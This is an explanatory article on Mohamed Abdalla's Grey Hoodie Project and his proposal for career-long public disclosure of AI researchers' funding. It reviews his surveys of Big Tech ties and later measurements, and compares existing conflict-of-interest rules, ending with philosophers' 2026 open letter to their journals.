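# Mohamed Abdalla's recommendations on conflict-of-interest disclosure in AI research

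## Who is Mohamed Abdalla, and what problem did he want to solve?

Mohamed Abdalla is a Canadian computer scientist who works on the medical uses and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He and his brother Moustafa wrote *The Grey Hoodie Project: Big Tobacco, Big Tech, and the Threat on Academic Integrity*, which they posted as a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) in September 2020 and published at a conference in May 2021. The brothers argued that technology companies' money gives them influence over academic research on AI's effects on society. They wanted researchers to disclose all their funding and universities to state their position on such money. They also wanted anyone who studies the social effects of AI to be financially independent of the companies that build it.

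Abdalla was a doctoral student at the time. According to his web page, he received his PhD in computer science in 2022 from the University of Toronto, where he belonged to the group for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Before moving to Alberta, he was an assistant scientist at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital network in Ontario. He is now an assistant professor of medicine and an adjunct in computing science at the University of Alberta, according to his staff page, *Mohamed Abdalla, PhD*. He also holds a research chair from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, at Amii, one of Canada's three national AI institutes. When the chair was announced, he told Brooks (2025), in *Strengthening Canada’s AI talent ecosystem*, that he hoped to help Alberta Health Services, the province's health system, develop and deploy AI.

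Most of his publications are clinical, on topics such as the privacy of doctors' notes, chest X-ray software that works less well for some groups of patients, and waiting times for specialists. His medical work is relevant to the Grey Hoodie paper because people in medicine have argued about industry money for much longer than computer scientists have, and Abdalla had worked with people in tobacco policy. He has kept returning to the paper's subject, with a 2023 study of Big Tech's presence in language-processing research and a 2024 study of how far that field relies on what companies produce.

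His doubts about the companies began when he was an intern at Google in the summer of 2017, as he told the journalist Williams (2021) in *The paper has been very divisive*. At the monthly company-wide meetings, he said, conservative employees who asked whether the search engine was biased against right-wing media met with disrespect, and executives passed the hardest questions to lawyers. Abdalla disagreed with the people asking, but the procedure bothered him because a bad process that produces an agreeable result can produce a disagreeable one once the leadership changes. He liked his team and did not think Google had a malicious plan. His own paper likewise criticizes how a system works and mostly does not criticize the character of the people in it.

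### Conflicts of interest without bad intent

A conflict of interest exists when a researcher's financial or personal ties could bias their judgement, whether or not they do. Having one does not mean the researcher has done anything wrong. A professor who takes a company's grant and then writes a damning paper about its products still has a conflict of interest.

Abdalla explained in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity*, how company funding could bias research, and said that "no one needs to be acting maliciously" for this to happen. Technology companies award research grants, as public research councils do. The employees who choose the winners tend to be senior, and people seldom become senior in a firm whose outlook they reject. When a proposal starts from assumptions they think are wrong (for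 instance, that markets cannot be trusted to solve a problem), they will sincerely rate it as less promising. Academics need grants to get hired and larger ones to get tenure, a permanent post. They can see which proposals win and have every reason to adjust their next research question a little. After enough rounds of grants, few people in the field still ask questions that the companies' staff would not fund.

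He described two other routes. One is self-censorship. The organisers of a conference that gets half its budget from sponsors do not need to be threatened, because they can work out what would happen if they lost the money. The other is exposure. Many computer scientists pass through a technology company as interns or scholarship holders before their own views on ethics have settled, and some will absorb the views they find there. Abdalla worried that nearly everyone had been through the same environment, though he did not think that a Microsoft scholarship steers a professor's research twenty years later.

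Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist and co-founder of Black in AI, made a similar point in December 2020 during a panel that VentureBeat reported. She said that a single person might manage to keep funding and work apart, but if many people take money from one source, the community as a whole will drift towards work that serves that source. Because the claim is about a whole field, individual researchers who take a company's money and still criticise the company do not refute the claim. But to establish it, someone would have to show that funded and unfunded researchers ask different questions, or that the same researchers change their questions after they receive funding.

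Abdalla also had conflicts of interest by his own definition, and the brothers listed them. His funding came mostly from the Canadian government, followed by the University of Toronto, its Centre for Ethics and the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI institute that drew about a third of its budget from industry. He had interned at Google. The brothers also wrote in the preprint that members of his immediate family had worked for Big Tech, but this is missing from the revised text. Moustafa, then at Harvard Medical School, had nothing to report. Asked about his own conflicts, Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that he could not claim to be "a clean slate".

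### From preprint to publication

The paper's first academic venue was the Resistance AI workshop in December 2020, part of NeurIPS, the largest annual conference of AI researchers. Acceptance there is weak evidence of what the wider field thought, because the organisers' summary, NeurIPS's *Resistance AI Workshop*, starts from the premise that AI research has been concentrating power in the hands of governments and companies. Academics at another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", Williams reported, and Abdalla agreed that it was "clearly very divisive". The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) did accept it, and the programme for AIES's *Poster session 5* lists it for Friday 21 May 2021.

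In the meantime, news about Google strengthened the paper's case. In October 2020 a leaked document revealed the company's plan to use "academic allies" against the European Commission's proposals on competition. In December Timnit Gebru, who researched AI ethics at Google, said the company had fired her after she resisted its attempts to suppress her work, and further leaks showed Google encouraging its researchers to "strike a positive tone" about its technology. Abdalla told Williams that a theoretical paper had become "a practical, applied paper", which is partly right. The October document does concern outside academics, but the two December stories are about Google's treatment of its own employees. They show something about the company's attitude to criticism but little about its influence over universities.

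The brothers also softened their language between the preprint and the revision. They replaced "group-think" among researchers on fairness in AI with a "concentration of influence". They had advised academics to view corporate initiatives "with cynicism", but in the revision they recommend learning from other fields' experience with them. Their proposals hardly changed, except that they added a separate code for AI ethics research.

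### The comparison with tobacco

The brothers defined "Big Tech" as 14 companies, including Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and OpenAI. They compiled the list by asking researchers in Abdalla's department which firms they would count. Abdalla called the list restrictive and argued that a longer one could only make the companies' influence look larger.

In the brothers' view, tobacco companies funded universities for four purposes: to appear socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to influence the questions individual scientists asked, and to find sympathetic academics they could use. For each purpose, the paper compares what tobacco companies did with what technology companies have done.

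The tobacco companies first worked on their public image. In the 1950s, after *Reader's Digest* told a mass readership about the link between smoking and lung cancer, they hired a public relations firm. On the firm's advice, they ran a full-page newspaper advertisement promising to put people's health above every other consideration, and they began to fund academic research. Their Council for Tobacco Research had distinguished scientists on its advisory board, but Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that more lawyers than scientists helped distribute the money, and that the council refused any proposal that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. At trial, the companies' lawyers could show jurors a list of the universities the council had supported.

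The brothers compare the Partnership on AI to the Council. Amazon, Facebook, Google and others founded the Partnership in 2016 to study good practice in AI, and by late 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Amnesty International. VentureBeat reported that an MIT researcher had said no non-profit, including the ACLU and MIT, had any power in it, and that the digital rights group Access Now had resigned, partly because the Partnership was not changing how its corporate members behaved. The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, answered that changing large companies takes time. The comparison is loose, because the Council paid for research and picked the topics, whereas the complaint about the Partnership is that charities lend it their good reputations without controlling what it does.

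Abdalla's example of a funder trying to influence events and decisions came from his own university. Imperial Tobacco withdrew its money from a University of Toronto law conference after law students had helped to bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. He had no similar example of a technology company punishing a university, and he offered counts instead. NeurIPS had had at least two Big Tech sponsors at its highest tier every year since 2015, and more than five in recent years. Only one ethics-related workshop at NeurIPS in five years had no organiser from Big Tech, a 2018 workshop on AI in financial services that featured the heads of AI at large banks. The conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which exists to examine the social effects of AI systems, had received Big Tech money at the top level every year. Google had paid in all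 three years, and Microsoft and Facebook in two each.

These figures show that the companies were present almost everywhere, but not what effect their presence had. Tobacco researchers could compare symposia on second-hand smoke that had industry sponsors with those that did not, and they found the sponsored ones more skewed and of poorer quality. Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that nobody could do the same for AI, since there were no events without Big Tech sponsorship to compare. He found this worrying in itself, and fairly so, but without that comparison, the case that the companies' presence gave them influence rests on what happened in another industry and on a plausible view of human nature.

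The tobacco companies used both money and intimidation on individual scientists. They paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping pet birds, which let them say the science was still unsettled. They also took out newspaper advertisements attacking Stanton Glantz, a leading critic at the University of California, San Francisco, and worked with politicians to cut off his public funding. The brothers report no such campaign by a technology company against a professor. Their evidence here is about grants. In their survey of four universities, 58% of the AI ethics faculty whose funding they could trace had received money directly from Big Tech.

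"The Grey Hoodie Project" takes its name from Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's covert effort to find European scientists with no previous ties to tobacco who might testify against smoking restrictions. Abdalla explained that computer scientists are more likely to wear grey hoodies than white coats. His main example from technology is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who took advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. Another example is a George Mason University professor whose research Google had funded indirectly. The professor criticised the antitrust case against Google and then joined the Federal Trade Commission, which later dropped the case. Abdalla called this example weak and said he had no proof that the money had changed anything. He included it because Google had responded that the watchdog group behind the story got much of its own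 money from Oracle, a rival. He argued that if funding from a technology company is a reason to distrust a watchdog, it is also a reason to distrust the academics Google funds.

For Abdalla, advice to governments is at stake. Policymakers hear from industry, academics and the public. If industry has picked the academics, two of those three groups represent industry, and a busy official has no easy way to tell.

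Williams quotes the brothers' two reasons for choosing tobacco. It has "a rich literature" against which to compare present conduct, and it provokes disgust, a "negative gut reaction" they meant to use to make readers look harder at Big Tech. In the preprint, they acknowledge that the two industries affect society differently and that most people have considered Big Tech a net benefit. They also acknowledge that they had limited insight into technology companies' motives. What is known of the tobacco companies' motives came out of years of litigation, and no lawsuit had yet forced technology companies to hand over comparable files.

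The brothers also did not claim that the companies in general intend to distort research. Abdalla thought some executives had acted knowingly, such as those at Google who planned a conference to sway policymakers on antitrust and invited a token critic for balance. He assumed the rest acted in good faith, and the brothers wrote in the paper that they were not questioning individual researchers' integrity. This makes the tobacco comparison an awkward fit, because the tobacco companies knew what their products did and paid to hide it, while the mechanism Abdalla describes would work even among honest people. The argument about grants, careers and sponsors does not need the analogy. A reader who fully accepts the analogy will infer a more serious accusation than the brothers made, which may be part of the reason some reviewers found the paper conspiratorial.

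The brothers accepted that a complete break between universities and Big Tech might be impossible. The published paper sets out one principle, one longer-term reform and four steps for the meantime:

- People who claim to study the effects of these companies' technologies on society should be financially independent of the companies.
- Academics should consider giving AI ethics research tighter rules of its own, apart from those of computer science departments.
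- Every researcher should post complete funding information online, with all past affiliations.
- Universities should publish their position on whether Big Tech may fund researchers directly.
- The field of AI ethics should debate its dealings with industry, including whether it may seek outside money at all.
- Computer scientists should actively seek out people who disagree with them.

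## What would researchers have to disclose, and what would it show?

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) devoted three sentences to their disclosure proposal. They wrote that every researcher "should be required to post their complete funding information online" and should list all past affiliations, so that others can study networks of researchers. They proposed this because missing information had been the "biggest stumbling block" when they tried to find out who funded academics.

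Researchers would list their ties on their own web pages. Each list would cover a whole career, whereas a conflict-of-interest statement in an article covers ties that bear on that article and reaches only people who open it. Anyone could also gather the lists for a whole department. This suits the brothers' argument, which is about the drift of a field rather than any one result.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a case of the kind that the list of affiliations would help with. An article on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom held company posts that they had not listed beside their university ones. One was a vice-president at Meta. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name the authors or the companies.

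The brothers left most of the details open. They did not say who would enforce the requirement, though they expected effective solutions to come from governments or institutions. They set no minimum amount, so a professor might have to list a paid train fare. Their wording puts no time limit on past affiliations, but it leaves unclear whether "complete" funding information means current grants or everything since graduate school. They did not mention relatives, shares, consulting fees or gifts in kind, such as free computing time on a company's servers, which can matter as much as cash to someone training AI models. A personal record would also miss money that a company gives to a department, an arrangement the brothers suggested universities might consider.

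Abdalla's own disclosures show how much these choices matter. In the preprint, he and his brother meant to disclose all present and past connections to Big Tech, so that nobody could discredit the work by revealing one later. In the revision, they left out Abdalla's relatives' jobs and described the Vector Institute's money more vaguely, as coming partly from "industry" instead of "Big Tech". Neither version gives amounts or a date for his Google internship.

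Abdalla's proposal as written would require him to disclose the internship and the Vector funding, but probably not his relatives' jobs. The preprint disclosed those jobs too, so it went further than the rule he proposed. It also disclosed where Vector's money came from, which a list of funders alone would not show.

### The survey of four universities

The proposal came out of a survey of computer science professors at two public universities, Toronto and Berkeley, and two private ones, MIT and Stanford. The brothers took each department's online staff list and removed emeritus professors and anyone outside the tenure-track research stream, which left 267 people. They used department pages to identify 135 professors who worked on AI. They counted 49 professors as working on AI ethics because each had published at least one paper on AI's effects on society since January 2015.

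For each professor, the brothers looked for a CV or personal website and asked three questions. Had the professor ever won a grant or award from one of the 14 companies? Had one of the companies paid for any part of their doctoral or postdoctoral training? Had they ever worked for one, including as an intern, consultant or visiting researcher? The brothers answered each question "yes", "no" or "unknown", using "unknown" when the professor had not published enough information to tell. If a CV listed no company grant, they wrote "no", because they chose to treat published CVs as complete even though they knew that people might leave grants out.

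The table gives their counts. "Direct funding" covers the first question and "any financial tie" covers all three. The last column shows the lowest and highest possible shares, counting every unknown as a no for the lowest and as a yes for the highest.

| Group | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding, all faculty | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
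| Direct funding, AI faculty | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| Direct funding, AI ethics faculty | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |
| Any financial tie, all faculty | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% to 91% |
| Any financial tie, AI faculty | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% to 93% |
| Any financial tie, AI ethics faculty | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% to 98% |

The 58% figure for AI ethics faculty bears most directly on the brothers' case. They could classify 33 of the 49 professors, and 19 of the 33 had received direct funding. The true share is between 39% (19 of 49), if none of the other 16 ever took a company grant, and 71% (35 of 49), if all of them did. Nobody can tell from these counts whether most AI ethics professors at the four universities had taken Big Tech's grants. The range is wider for all computer science faculty, because 118 of the 267 were unknown.

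Full disclosure would show whether each of the 16 is a yes or a no, which would reduce the range to a single number. It would also show whether the 14 professors marked "no" were marked correctly. If some of them had left company grants off their CVs, the true share could be above 71%.

The figures for financial ties of any kind are more reliable. Even if all 16 unknown professors had no tie, 65% of the AI ethics faculty would still have had one, so the brothers were right that most did. But the category is broad enough to count a professor who interned for one summer fifteen years ago the same as one who consults for Google today. Abdalla included early-career ties to measure exposure to the companies' way of thinking. Readers who doubt that this exposure matters will care more about the direct funding.

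The survey shows no sign that companies favoured ethics researchers. Among professors whose funding was known, 58% of both AI faculty in general and AI ethics faculty had direct funding. The brothers had included the general AI group because they suspected that a high figure for ethics faculty might be explained by the companies' interest in AI of any kind.

In the paper's table of AI faculty with any financial tie, broken down by university, the rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat the numbers for AI ethics faculty, so the four rows add up to 103 professors instead of 135. The table above uses the paper's totals, which add up to 135.

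### How people misread the figures

The usual mistake in quoting the paper's figures is to drop the words "with known funding". Abdalla did this himself when he told the Future of Life Institute that 52% of all computer science faculty had received a grant or award from Big Tech and that 84% had some financial connection. For all faculty at the four universities, he had established 29% and 47%. The paper prints these lower figures in brackets beside the higher ones, but people seldom quote them.

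Casper and colleagues went further in a caption, writing that "the large majority of academic CS faculty" have taken money from Big Tech or worked for it. The survey covered four leading research universities in North America, where companies probably recruit and fund more heavily than elsewhere, and its counts do not establish a majority even there.

All four headline percentages also cover a whole career, so the 52% is not the share of these professors who had company grants in 2020. A single small award was enough for a "yes", so the figure also doesn't measure how much of anyone's budget the companies paid.

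A fifth figure, 59%, comes from a separate count in the same paper. The brothers searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary published after 2015 on machine learning and fairness, bias, ethics, racism or disparity. They got 68 results, removed those by the journals' own journalists, and kept the 17 that dealt with AI's effects on society. Ten of the 17 had at least one author with a past or present financial involvement with Big Tech. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) reported this as 59% of papers on the subject in "top AI journals", but the articles were opinion pieces in two general science journals. With only 17 articles, one more or one fewer with such an author would change the figure by about six percentage points.

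### The same obstacle in 2023

Abdalla found the same information missing when he co-led a study of language-processing research, *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023). The team picked one author at random from each paper at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. Five team members then searched for these authors' CVs and websites. Some authors withdrew and others could not be reached, which left 681.

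Of the faculty members with information online, 66% had received industry funding. The share was 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe. Among students with information online, 74% had held a company internship or scholarship. Europe's share was 65%, much closer to the other regions than it was for faculty. The team thought this might mean that younger European researchers were coming to depend more on industry, but noted that data from one conference in one year could not confirm it.

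Like the 58%, the 66% leaves out everyone whose funding the team could not find. The team acknowledged that these gaps might not be random. People with many industry ties might choose not to post a CV, or they might be more likely to advertise their awards.

This time the team also measured how reliably a person can collect such information from the web. Another author repeated the search for 20 people. For company grants, the two readers listed exactly the same companies 54% of the time and agreed on whether there had been any grant 85% of the time. The check was small, and the grant figures must rest on fewer than 20 people, since 54% of 20 is not a whole number. In most disagreements, one reader found a grant and the other found nothing, partly because search engines ranked the same person's pages differently for different users. A standard record in one place would remove most of that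 problem.

The study's recommendation is narrower than the one in the Grey Hoodie paper. It covers one field, and only financial relationships with industry rather than all funding. It is also more practical. The team wanted the people who run the language-processing community to push for a central, standardised database of these relationships, modelled on ORCID, the registry that gives each researcher a unique identifier. They did not argue over whether industry money does harm, but said the field needed better information before it could decide.

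Such a database would be incomplete if people could leave it. The team had already met this problem, because European data protection law required them to tell every author about their file and let them opt out, and nine asked to be removed. Even Abdalla, a leading advocate of career-long disclosure, did not repeat his past affiliations in every paper. The study's acknowledgements list three German funders but not his time at Google.

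### What newer measurements add

Since then, several teams have measured industry ties on a much larger scale, mostly using information that papers already contain. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked the employers listed on 58,687 language-processing papers. About 28% had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024.

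For 2022, Abdalla and colleagues had put the share at 14%. Both teams used the ACL's online archive, but not exactly the same conferences. Most of the difference probably comes from what they counted as industry. Abdalla's team looked for the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange, a list that excludes private firms such as OpenAI, while Bosten and Kleinberg accepted any employer that looked like a for-profit company. This is a good reason to ask researchers to post all their funding, not just their ties to "Big Tech", so that each reader can apply their own definition.

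Authors' employers are easy to count, but counting them misses the tie that worried Abdalla most, industry funding of academics. A professor with a large Google grant and no Google job counts as a pure academic. Gnewuch and Ruas, working with another co-author of the 2023 study, therefore looked at the funders that authors thanked in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Industry had funded 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The yearly share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

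This 10% is compatible with the 58% and the 66% because a survey of CVs counts a professor who won one company award in 2012 as funded for life, while the professor's papers count toward the 10% only when an author acknowledges company money. The 10% is also a minimum, because authors do not always name their funders. NeurIPS was missing from the team's database.

Counts that rely on the ACL archive also miss a growing share of the work of established language-processing researchers. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 of these researchers and found that the share of their papers at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. A record attached to each researcher would still apply when they published at a different conference.

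Government data can partly replace disclosure of researchers' jobs. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to US Census employment records and tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades without asking them to disclose anything. Employment records do not list research grants, though, so the public still depends on what researchers and companies choose to publish about those.

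The best evidence of how much researchers leave undisclosed comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public sources for authors who had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken their money or written papers with their staff. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers gave any sign of one.

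The study also shows what researchers could do with a fuller record. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, so a small group with lasting relationships did much of the industry-linked work. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Abdalla's argument predicts this pattern, in which funded and unfunded researchers ask different questions. But the pattern does not show that the money changed what anyone studied, since companies may fund people who already study users. To find out which happened, someone would need dated records to compare a researcher's topics before and after the funding began.

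Some of the academics who edited these papers had posted CVs, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues could also check how much their public sources had missed. For each year in which a CV listed company funding, they looked for that funding in published funding statements and the companies' lists of award winners. They found it for 14% of those years. The sample was small, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 25%. But even at 25%, three-quarters of the funded years were visible only because the editors had voluntarily done what Abdalla wanted to require of everyone.

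## How do his proposals compare with existing disclosure rules?

AI researchers already work under several disclosure rules, but none of the main ones produces the public, career-long record that Abdalla wanted. Conferences and journals ask about ties relevant to a single paper. Universities and research funders also ask about personal income, but mostly keep the answers private. The closest working model is a US government database of doctors' ties to companies, which the companies report.

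### Conferences

NeurIPS first required authors to disclose financial conflicts of interest in 2020. Its paper template instructs them to declare the funding that supported the work and any related financial activities outside it. Authors add this section only to the final version because it could reveal their identities to reviewers, so it doesn't affect whether the paper is accepted.

Most conflict-of-interest rules in computer science govern who may review a paper rather than what funding its authors must disclose. NeurIPS authors list their recent employers and close collaborators on OpenReview, the submission website, so that the organisers can avoid assigning papers to the authors' colleagues. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes FAccT's papers, has a conflict-of-interest policy that deals mainly with who may review or edit a paper. A professor whose laboratory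 is funded entirely by Google can comply fully with such rules as long as no close colleague reviews the work.

FAccT also has a statement on sponsorship, which covers the money the conference takes. Abdalla and Abdalla doubted that the statement could prevent unconscious bias. Readers have to look at the acknowledgements in each paper to find out who pays its authors.

### Journals

*Nature* publishes a competing-interests statement with each article. Authors declare research funding from any organisation that could gain or lose by the publication, any recent, present or expected job at one, and personal financial interests such as shares and fees. *Science*'s policy also covers political, religious and other beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication, as the philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out when commenting on O'Connor and Callender's *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to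 Grow Up* (2026). He added that neither journal's policy mentions paid travel.

Medical journals use a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Authors first list everything that supported the manuscript since they began planning it. They then list their ties from the past 36 months to any organisation whose interests the paper might affect. The form has separate lines for grants, consulting fees, travel, shares, and gifts of equipment or services, and it sets no minimum amount. A company's free computing time plainly counts. But authors fill in a new form for each manuscript, and after three years they no longer have to list a grant unrelated to the new paper.

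### Universities and governments

At the University of Toronto, academic staff report conflicts of interest and paid outside work to the people who run their department or faculty. Readers of their papers do not see these reports. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, wrote in his reply to O'Connor and Callender that he files a similar disclosure with his university and would add the AI work at the next update.

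The main US federal rule covers researchers who apply for money from the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. They must tell their university about payments and shares related to their work if the total value from one company exceeds $5,000, counting payments from the previous 12 months. The university then decides whether these interests could affect the federally funded research. If it finds a conflict involving a senior researcher, it must post the details online or give them to anyone who asks.

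Many computer scientists never apply for health research funding, so the rule does not cover them. It also concerns personal finances. When a company pays a university for a professor's research, the grant does not count because it is not the professor's income, although Abdalla's survey recorded such grants as direct funding.

California's disclosure rule comes closer to covering that kind of money. When a private sponsor funds the work of a professor at a state university such as Berkeley, the professor files a form about personal income and gifts from that sponsor and investments in it. The form is a public record, so anyone can ask for it.

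Congress created Open Payments, the database about doctors, in 2010 through the Physician Payments Sunshine Act. Drug and device companies report what they pay or give to doctors and teaching hospitals, including research money. The government publishes the company's name, the amount, the date and the purpose after the doctors have had a chance to dispute the entry. Because the companies do the reporting, the database includes doctors who have never posted a CV. A similar database for AI would solve the problem of the "unknowns" in Abdalla's survey, but it would require a law that defines which firms count as technology companies.

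| Rule | Who discloses | What | Minimum amount | Look-back period | Who can see it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Authors of accepted papers | Funding for the paper and related financial interests | None in the template | None in the template | Readers of the paper | None in the template |
| *Nature* | Authors | Funding, jobs and personal finances that the paper could affect | No fixed sum | The project, plus recent jobs | Readers of the article | Up to the editors |
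| ICMJE form | Authors | Support for the paper and ties to organisations it could affect | None | The whole project for support, 36 months for other ties | Readers, through the journal's statement | Editors may treat deliberate omission as misconduct |
| University of Toronto | Academic staff | Conflicts and paid outside work | No general sum | Mainly current activities | University managers | Up to the university |
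| US health research rule | Researchers seeking federal health money | Personal payments and shares related to their work | $5,000 | 12 months for payments | The university, and the public where it finds a conflict | The funder can suspend the grant |
| California form (Berkeley) | Professors with private research sponsors | Personal income, investments and gifts from the sponsor | $500 of income, $2,000 of investments, $50 of gifts | 12 months | Anyone, on request | State fines |
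| Open Payments | Drug and device companies | Payments and gifts to doctors and teaching hospitals | $10, or $100 in a year, before inflation | Each calendar year | Anyone, online | Fines for each missing payment, higher if deliberate |
| Abdalla's proposal | Every researcher | All funding and past affiliations | None set | Unlimited for affiliations, unclear for funding | Anyone, online | None set |

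### One professor under each rule

Suppose a professor publishes a paper on bias in a company's chatbot. Four years ago, the company gave her laboratory a research grant, which she spent on another project. She also interned at the company as a student, and she ran the new paper's experiments with free computing credits from the company.

The credits are the easiest tie to find. They supported the paper, so she would have to name the company at NeurIPS, in *Nature*, and on the ICMJE form. The federal health rule probably wouldn't cover them, because the company gave them to her laboratory, not to her. In California, they could require the sponsor form if the company had earmarked them for her research. Abdalla's rule does not mention gifts in kind, so she might leave the credits out.

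Few of the existing rules would reveal the grant to readers. It is a year too old for the ICMJE form, and *Nature* would require her to disclose it only if it had paid for the research in the article. At NeurIPS, she would have to judge whether it was related. If she works at Berkeley, she should have filed a form when the grant began, and someone who knew to ask might still be able to get that form. At Toronto, administrators would know about the grant because the university handled the money, but a reader in another country would not. A payments database for technology companies would show the grant, with its date and amount. Abdalla's proposed record would also show it if "complete" covers grants that have ended.

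Only Abdalla's rule would clearly require disclosure of the internship. The internship happened too long ago for the journals' rules to cover it, and Open Payments excludes wages that companies pay their own employees.

So the paper would disclose one tie, and her public record would list two or three. The longer list would not necessarily be more useful, because the brothers did not ask for dates or amounts. An internship in 2009 and a million-dollar grant would each take up one line. The doctors' database, which includes dates and amounts, would be more helpful to someone trying to work out whether company money had changed her research.

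### How well researchers comply

These comparisons assume that people follow the rules, but many people doing research on technology companies do not. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's research blog listed more than a thousand people who had received its fellowships or open awards. In OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications, they found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta or Facebook as a funder.

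One figure counts people and the other counts papers, so the gap between them doesn't show that more than half of the recipients hid their funding. Some recipients may have published nothing relevant, and others may have published several papers. OpenAlex can also miss a funder that the authors named. The gap is still a reason to look more closely at individual papers. The team did this in its 2026 study and found that most of the papers with industry ties contained no sign of them.

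Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found several papers whose authors named a company as their funder but declared no competing interests. These authors were evidently not hiding the money. The team guesses that researchers see their industry ties as unimportant or irrelevant to their choices. If so, a rule that lets authors decide which ties are relevant will miss many of the ties it is meant to catch, which is a good argument for Abdalla's demand that researchers list everything.

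Confusion about the rules probably explains some of the rest. Cailin O'Connor, who worked on the 2025 paper, wrote in the discussion of the philosophers' letter that professors in California must disclose privately paid travel. Lin, who also teaches there, replied that most don't have to unless they make decisions for the university or the trip is part of a research grant. If two professors who have thought about disclosure disagree about what their state requires, others will presumably make honest mistakes.

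Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported several cases in which academics with substantial funding from a company had edited or reviewed research relevant to that company. Rules that only stop reviewers from judging their friends' work would not have prevented this. The team wanted journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors for disclosures more than once, audit past papers, and punish failures to disclose, with retraction as a possible penalty for authors. It also suggested conflict-of-interest databases shared by several journals. These would be fairly similar to Abdalla's record, except that journals rather than researchers would maintain them.

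Even an honest disclosure statement can get lost once other people cite the paper. Abdalla and Abdalla give the example of Eric Schmidt, who cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. A public record would have let a congressional aide look up the author, though it would not have forced Schmidt to mention the funding.

### The philosophers' open letter

Philosophers have started to ask for rules that medicine and general science journals already have. In July 2026 O'Connor, of the University of California, Irvine, and Craig Callender, of the University of California, San Diego, publicised an open letter to philosophy journals. Leiter Reports (2026) quoted a passage in which the signatories propose that all such journals require authors to disclose any potential conflict that "would reasonably appear to relate to" their research. In UC Irvine's *Philosophers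 call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), O'Connor explained the timing by saying that philosophy and industry had become much more closely connected in the previous five years.

Under the letter's proposals, authors would report industry funding, paid jobs and consulting, personal investments, and personal relationships with employees of relevant companies, according to the Chinese news report *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系* (许, 2026). Journals would give authors a standard checklist and print the answers with the paper. Journals would also add disclosures to papers already published and, where necessary, correct or retract papers whose authors had failed to disclose. By 12 July, more than 200 people had signed the letter, including Naomi Oreskes, a historian known for her work on how industries manufacture doubt about science.

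Some journals already have the kind of disclosure rule Abdalla recommends. *Philosophy of Science*, for example, requires all authors to provide a competing-interest declaration when they submit, according to its *Publishing ethics* page.

The letter follows the journals' model, in which each disclosure is made for a specific paper. It is narrower than Abdalla's proposal because it leaves out ties that have no apparent bearing on the research. It is also stricter in some ways, because it covers investments and personal relationships, which the Abdalla brothers did not mention, and sets a penalty, which they did not.

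Lin signed the letter but worried about the burden. He said he could probably never work out who had sponsored all his conference trips over the past 20 years. This objection applies more strongly to Abdalla's proposal than to the letter, because a career-long rule with no minimum amount might require Lin to try to trace those trips. He also worried that people would use the information against researchers in ways nobody intended.

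Another commenter, J.P. Loo, suggested a "register of interests", where a researcher would list such trips once and then refer readers to the list. People could follow a researcher's ties over time, and nobody would have to update old papers. This is very nearly what Abdalla proposed, and Loo did not know of any discipline that had such a register. A third commenter asked about researchers who have signed non-disclosure agreements with companies, and got no answer. Such agreements are difficult for any rule that relies on researchers to report their ties, since they may forbid the disclosure.

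The philosopher Victor Kumar accepted disclosure but objected to the letter's emphasis. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* and in his comments on the letter, he argued that professional and social incentives distort AI ethics more than company money does, and in the opposite direction, because most of the literature is already critical of AI. Callender replied that a small amount of industry-funded work can have a disproportionate effect, as a handful of scientists did in promoting doubt about climate change. Kumar may be right about the literature, but readers should still know who paid for a given paper. His point is a reason not to treat a declaration of no conflicts as proof of impartiality.

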